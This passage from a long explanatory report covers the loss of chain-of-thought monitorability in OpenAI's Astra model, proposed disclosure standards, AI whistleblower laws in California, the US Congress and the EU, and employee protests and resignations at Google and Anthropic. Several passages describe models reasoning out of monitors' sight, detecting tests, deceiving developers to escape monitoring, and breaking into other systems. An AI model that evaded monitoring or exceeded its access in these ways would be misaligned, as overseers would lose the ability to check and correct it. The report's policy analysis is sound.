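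OpenAI decided that Astra's better alignment justified the release. It described alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Three days later Pachocki wrote that the ability to test alignment methods was "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves". He is right that a developer needs a way to know whether a model's good behaviour will last. That makes the loss of monitorability more serious than OpenAI's reasons for the release imply.

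### Causes other than architecture

Pachocki gives three causes for the decline in his essay. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep them separate from the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, have made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

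None of these causes requires recurrent depth, so a ban on loops would not have kept Astra as readable as its predecessors. Pachocki hopes to slow the decline by studying how different training aims interact and by giving monitors access to a model's internal numbers as well as its text.

Still, architecture may have contributed to Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but it does not extend this assurance to that ability. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having been a significant factor.

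*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI on 10 November 2026 and co-written by Pachocki, partly supports the critics. It reports that better text prediction and some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The researchers call these measures imperfect indicators but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Pachocki's claim that the trend does not depend on architecture can still be true, because a design change can speed up a decline that would have happened anyway.

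In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale it then used, did not seem to harm monitorability much, but warned that larger training runs might be different. That reassuring result held for less than a year, so the ACM code's requirement that developers keep reassessing unpredictable systems looks sensible.

### Proposals for disclosure and a shared standard

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could disclose:

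a. The opaque serial depth of their most advanced models, with an outside organisation to verify the figures.

b. Evidence about how easy those models are to monitor, which outside experts would review about every six months.

c. A policy on which architectures they consider risky, and how they would trade performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers internal prototypes as well as released products, partly because a company loses less by abandoning a bad design early. The verifier could interview employees without seeing the architecture, which addresses concerns about trade secrets. Employees would also have a way to tell the verifier if the company's figures were false, though this protection would depend on their feeling safe enough to use it.

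*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much detection improves when monitors can read the reasoning. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

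OpenAI has probably published the most about the decline in its own models' monitorability. In April 2026 it released many of its monitorability tests for others to use, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The Astra system card also reports unflattering results in more detail than any law obviously required. OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. This commitment is voluntary, and outsiders cannot yet test it because OpenAI did not say where the limit was. Pachocki wants outside bodies to enforce safety bars on every developer.

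Google DeepMind's main contribution is the depth measure and a free program for calculating it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the measure to the Gemma models, whose designs were already public, but not to Gemini, Google's flagship. In the autumn, Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its systems similar to an employee's. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except about model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. An outsider would need that information to assess recurrent depth. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

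Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the 2025 paper, and Korbak and Balesni, its first two authors, had joined OpenAI since then. All three said they had raised concerns inside the company about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. Balesni had also been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

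OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it agreed with them that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI". The researchers dispute OpenAI's account of the firings. Korbak says that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and that he received nothing in writing.

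OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Either way, the effort to agree on a shared standard lost people inside OpenAI who knew the technical problem well. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that some of their former colleagues may soon have to decide whether to raise their own concerns.

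## The Right to Warn letter and the whistleblower laws for AI workers

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between keeping their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay, and being free to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, found that the exit agreement forbade criticism of OpenAI for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach.

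Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later challenged Pachocki over Astra, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million, which he roughly estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Even after refusing, he was not entirely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

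Most departing employees signed the agreement. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, which summarises documents leaked to Vox, OpenAI gave some of them only a week to decide. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, but his signature was reportedly on some of the documents containing it. He may have signed them without reading closely.

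On 23 May, days after Vox's first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, NBC Los Angeles reported. *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that the company had released most former employees. OpenAI made these changes because of bad publicity, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the law that had let it propose such terms did not change.

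### What the letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

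The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements keep those employees quiet. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

a. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.

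b. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

c. They would support open criticism, and let these people raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.

d. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

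The last request goes furthest, though the signatories accepted that people should use the anonymous process first once a company had a good one. All four requests depend on companies agreeing to limit their own power. OpenAI had already agreed to much of the first, and in October 2024 it published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. But a company can rewrite its policy, and much of the effort since then has gone into changing the law.

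### A danger that breaks no law

The letter's main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries. Railway workers, for example, are protected when they report a hazardous condition, even if it breaks no rule. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, notes that Illinois protects any employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. But most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, whose general whistleblower law focuses on reports of lawbreaking.

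Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that opened in 1999 before anyone was sure whether it was legal. By the time the courts had decided, other services had appeared with slightly different technology, and the argument continued until 2005. An engineer who had to prove that a new AI design was illegal before she could safely report it might wait just as long.

Suppose a researcher at a large frontier developer in San Francisco learns that its next model will do most of its reasoning without writing it out. The company monitors its models by reading their chain of thought, so it will have little left to check. Her managers have heard her objections but are going ahead. Nothing in American law requires a readable chain of thought, so the plan is probably legal in itself. The table shows what she could report, and to whom, under each of four laws.

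| Law | Whom it protects | What the person must have good reason to believe | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Almost any employee in California | The company is breaking a law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or it is breaking SB 53's safety rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with power to investigate |
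| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The company is breaking a federal law on AI, or has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, a regulator, law enforcement, or someone inside the company with power to act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | People who learned of the problem through work, including contractors | The company has breached the AI Act or is very likely to | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited circumstances |

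### What California protects

Section 1102.5 would help the researcher if the plan broke a law, but not if it were only dangerous. The section also protects an employee who refuses to do something illegal, according to an employment lawyer's guide (Smith, 2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gave AI workers more to report by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about it. If a company's framework promised to monitor the model's reasoning, and the company stopped monitoring without removing the promise, any employee could report the violation under Labor Code section 1102.5. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this increase in reportable problems the law's major success. A company could avoid the violation by revising its framework, as long as it published the new version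 and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, or deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A member of the safety team would almost certainly qualify, but a researcher who designs architectures might not, although she could know more about the plan than anyone on that team. LawAI thinks that most people whose work relates to safety probably count, but a court may have to decide. The company must tell these employees about their rights, but it can do so by posting a notice that doesn't make clear who is covered.

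The danger she reports must also involve a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

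The researcher could argue that a model whose reasoning nobody can read will evade control more easily, but she would have much more trouble showing that this puts more than 50 people in danger at once. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger even for a joint he had studied for years. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so she would not have to prove it, but she would have to risk her job on a judge's view of what was reasonable. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reports, and points out that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

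If she meets these conditions, SB 53 protects reports to her managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which qualifying employees can use if they believe in good faith that the danger is real; they need no further grounds. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused. NASA's most senior managers never heard about the argument over Challenger's O-rings. This rule should make such ignorance less likely, though a quarter is a long time to wait when engineers are already training the model.

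Anonymity may not last either. Few people know about an unreleased architecture, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the person who complained. If the company identified and fired her, she would need to show reasonable cause, not just good faith, to win a retaliation claim under SB 53.

In court, the researcher would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would lose unless it could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge could grant temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether the dismissal might discourage other employees from speaking up.

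These rules could matter a great deal in a case like OpenAI's firing of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who say they had warned the company about new architectures. If the rules covered them and their warnings met the required standard, OpenAI would face a heavy burden of proof once there was evidence that the warnings contributed to the firings. Korbak's communications with METR would be harder to defend, since METR is not on the list of protected recipients. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaching its rules on sensitive information, which is the type of independent reason a company would need to prove.

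### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress) had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in the Senate when Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Grassley had earlier written to Altman about OpenAI's exit agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill would help the researcher more than SB 53 does. It would protect her whatever her job at the company, and it would protect independent contractors too. It covers any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, so she would not have to predict fifty casualties. This standard has applied to federal employees for decades. She could warn a member of Congress as well as a regulator. If the company fired her, she could seek reinstatement, compensation and twice her lost pay with interest.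 No contract could waive her rights under the bill.

She might struggle to meet the bill's requirement that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. If the company built a new monitor that read the model's internal numbers instead of its text, it could argue that it had responded, and she would have to show that the response was inadequate. She might be right but, like Boisjoly, lack the data to prove it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They support the bill, and one of them, Karl Koch, runs a nonprofit for AI whistleblowers. Their objection still seems sound, because employees' complaints are often about whether the company responded adequately.

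The bill was still pending in early November 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues thought gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader draft law from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, also has a section against retaliation. Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one meets in January 2027.

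Congress could also weaken California's existing law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of Obernolte's draft, would replace California's frontier safety rules with federal ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a Democratic co-author has since been reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. If a federal law displaced SB 53's duties, employees could no longer report their employer for breaking them, and would need equivalent federal duties and protections to be as safe as before.

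### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Like section 1102.5, it covers only reports of lawbreaking. The gap in protection is smaller in Europe because the AI Act makes more dangerous conduct illegal. For example, developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks.

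A researcher in the company's Paris office could therefore report the planned architecture if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the company was ignoring such a risk. She could do so before the release, because the directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen. If the company had studied the risk properly and decided to accept it, her position would be much weaker.

The directive protects employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. In California, section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee because a relative reported lawbreaking, but SB 53's own protections do not cover relatives. LawAI considers this gap a real deterrent in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act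 in time or the public faces imminent danger. This is closer to the Right to Warn letter's fourth request than either American law comes.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted channel. The researcher in San Francisco could send a report too, but she would probably have trouble enforcing a European protection against an American employer. SB 53 wouldn't protect her either, because it doesn't cover reports to the AI Office.

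### The people and pressures the laws miss

The California law that passed covers only employees, although frontier developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. According to LawAI, an early draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope it thought close to ideal. Some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they are really employees, but few would want to risk their contract to find out.

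Outside evaluators are in a worse position than employees. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent organisations who test models before release, often through a partnership in which the developer pays nothing. Such a researcher might find that a company had reported only its better test results. She has no job at the company to lose, but the company can cut off the access her work depends on. The federal bill covers independent contractors but not her. Gitau and colleagues propose extending it to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, which would include an evaluator with the kind of access METR has to Anthropic.

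Congress has had to close this kind of gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of these employees learned only after speaking up that the law didn't cover them, because they worked for private subsidiaries of the traded companies. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the law also covered employees of contractors.

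Critics also doubt that the penalties will deter anyone. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $10,000 fine would barely affect it, though a lawsuit could cost it much more. Gitau and colleagues propose federal fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals who retaliate deliberately.

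Equity remains a problem even after OpenAI's retreat. The federal bill would provide twice the lost pay but doesn't mention equity, which can be worth more than a salary at these companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value, and that employees often depend on the company to arrange a sale. They want one sentence added to make any seizure of equity unlawful retaliation. Gitau and colleagues also want protection for immigration status, since an employee on a work visa may fear losing the right to stay in the country more than losing the job.

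An agreement can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting because they do not know that the terms are invalid. The federal bill would let a whistleblower defeat such an agreement in court, but would not punish the company for writing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, does punish companies for such agreements, in one case with an $18 million penalty. California's SB 53 is also stronger than the federal bill on this point, because it forbids frontier developers to enter into contracts that block protected reports by the employees it covers.

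A researcher's report may achieve little even if the law fully protects the researcher. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no illegal conduct, and that no federal agency has an established responsibility for catastrophic AI risks. The attorney general can pass the warning to the governor, the legislature or another agency, but none of them has clear power to make the company keep its model's reasoning readable.

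### Reasons to keep protection narrow

The researcher's warning is about an architecture, which may be one of her employer's most valuable secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain its rivals' secrets by hiring their employees. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Public warnings can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon may help someone build one.

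These are good reasons to restrict what people can publish, but much weaker reasons to restrict a report to a government office that can keep it confidential. Yet federal trade secret law protects such a report only when its purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not mention trade secrets. A researcher who reveals a lawful but dangerous design to the attorney general may therefore be protected against dismissal and still worry about being sued. A secure government channel, with immunity for anyone who uses it properly, would meet most of the companies' legitimate concerns.

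Mistaken alarms are harder to deal with. A mistaken report can delay a useful product, damage colleagues' reputations and occupy officials who have few AI experts. LawAI expects employees who handle safety risks to make better-informed reports, which is an advantage of SB 53's focus on them. The dispute over Astra gives some reason for caution about mistaken reports, since capable people with years of experience could not agree on whether its design was dangerous. But it also shows why a law cannot protect only the warnings that turn out to be correct, because nobody could have known in advance whether they would be protected. Requiring reasonable cause is a fair compromise, and it would work as well for contractors and evaluators as for employees.

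Whistleblower laws also place little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that a developer can comply with the federal bill simply by not retaliating, and that some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have welcomed such protections. With so little burden to reduce, the narrow definition of a protected person is hard to justify on those grounds.

### Signs of whether the laws work

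The SEC's programme is the most encouraging precedent. It pays people for useful information, and between 2012 and mid-2025 it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, which suggests that many insiders will come forward under the right conditions. SB 53 offers no reward, and the federal bill would compensate people only for retaliation, so neither is likely to attract as many reports.

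A recent firing at OpenAI suggests that employees still have reason to be careful. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 might not have covered her concerns, because a product can harm many children in separate incidents, none large enough to count as catastrophic. Section 1102.5 would have applied if she reasonably believed that the launch was illegal.

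From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly report on the disclosures employees made under SB 53. The report will contain only anonymous, combined information. If it shows few disclosures, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the companies had few dangers to report or their employees were afraid to report them.

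## Refusing and resigning: Google's Project Maven and Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic

A researcher whose warnings change nothing can still refuse the work or leave the company. Both options are open to people whom whistleblower laws don't protect, but both face the replaceability objection that someone else will do the work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees refused together, and Google gave up its Project Maven contract with the military. Jacob Coxon acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his announcement drew more than 100 million views within days.

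### Google's refusal of Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. According to The Intercept (2018), a team at Google was developing software to help analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones, so they could better target air strikes against the Islamic State. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review. It also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help, as Gizmodo (2018) pointed out.

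Many employees learned about the project in late February 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) showed that Google's sales staff expected $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year.

The employees' letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (IT-Online, 2018). The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, and nearly 4,000 by May, when about a dozen employees were resigning. Some objected to using AI in drone warfare, while others thought executives had stopped listening. One told Gizmodo that complaining internally was not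 enough and that leaving was the strongest statement available.

On 1 June Greene said that Google would not renew the contract. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) attributed the decision to the company's hope of preventing a rebellion. The contract ran until March 2019, so the employees did not get the immediate cancellation they wanted.

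That month Google also published seven AI principles, which it called "concrete standards". One said that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". The company also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

a. Technology likely to cause overall harm.

b. Weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

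c. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

d. Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Its list of excluded uses might not even have ruled out Maven, since people could reasonably disagree about whether labelling drone images "directly facilitates" injury.

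The project continued after Google left. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the data company Palantir stepped in soon afterwards, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. IT Pro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* describes contracts for similar image analysis that did not mention Maven by name. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military was using Maven in every regional command by March 2026. According to research cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, 20 people can now use Maven to do targeting work that once took 2,000.

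This is good evidence for replaceability, at least when the refuser is one of several companies that can do the work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Google's exit delayed Maven at all. The employees did win changes at Google, including a public rule against weapons work and an internal process for reviewing ethical concerns.

### From a weapons pledge to "any lawful government purpose"

In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. In its new principles Google promised "appropriate human oversight", according to Jersey Evening Post (2025). This wording is weaker than the old pledges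 because Google decides how much oversight is appropriate, whereas an outsider can often tell whether a company is building a weapon. The pledges were voluntary, so Google broke no rule by withdrawing them.

A year later, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over similar limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 the government barred federal contractors from using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

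Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later approached a thousand. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits.

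The letter was partly a response to the problem that if one company refuses, another can take its place. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". But signing the letter did not commit anyone to act if their employer made a deal.

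OpenAI and Google both made deals with the Pentagon. At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's agreement. Sam Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. News of Google's deal broke in late April, only hours after more than 560 employees had published a letter asking Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

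Google's contract allows the military to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It says Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (Washington Examiner). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called it shameful.

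The employees had less power than in 2018, partly because fewer of them protested. The April letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Google could also point out that its competitors had already accepted similar terms, and the treatment of Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused.

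Some internal resistance succeeded. In February Google had withdrawn from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The review process that grew out of the Maven protest may therefore have outlasted the pledge.

Anthropic's refusal has had mixed results in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, under a law that defines the term more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition depends on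 what a company does, whatever its reasons. The judges pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's order still blocks the broader designation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. If the ruling stands, a developer could lose a customer's business for building in limits the customer doesn't want.

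### Coxon's resignation

Several senior people left AI companies in one week of February 2026, but not all of them left in protest over safety. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of "interconnected crises" beyond AI and of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) adds that bioterrorism was among his concerns. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because she expected the money to tempt the company into breaking its own rules. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI, posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

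Coxon's resignation was clearly a protest. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

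Coxon's post was mainly a warning about incentives. He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular violation, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when they were being tested. It is hard to confirm or refute a warning about incentives by investigating one company's conduct.

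Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. Both facts made his sincerity easier to believe, but they do not show that he was right.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on cognitive oversight, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He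 wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These statements are useful evidence of what people inside the company believe, because Hubinger and Marks had a professional interest in making Anthropic look good. They are weaker evidence of the size of the risk, since Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and he and Coxon had worked among people with similar views.

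Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. A similar post by Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, drew 6.1 million after he resigned in 2024, and Sharma's drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the American public had turned against data centres during 2026. Lichtenberg also notes that a claim can spread simply because people keep hearing it, so its reach is weak evidence that it is true.

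Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

It is harder to find anything that the companies changed because of Coxon. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says Anthropic had not issued a corporate response by 9 September. Both companies had paused some training while they investigated how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but Fortune (2026) had reported those pauses six days before he resigned. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that Coxon wanted companies to agree on a slower pace, or on a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances. Indulgexpress'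 *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says he accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Philosophers have studied this excuse for decades, often using weapons research as an example.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who cannot find work. George has small children and poor health, and his wife's job is putting a strain on the family. An older colleague offers him a well-paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue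 the research with more zeal.

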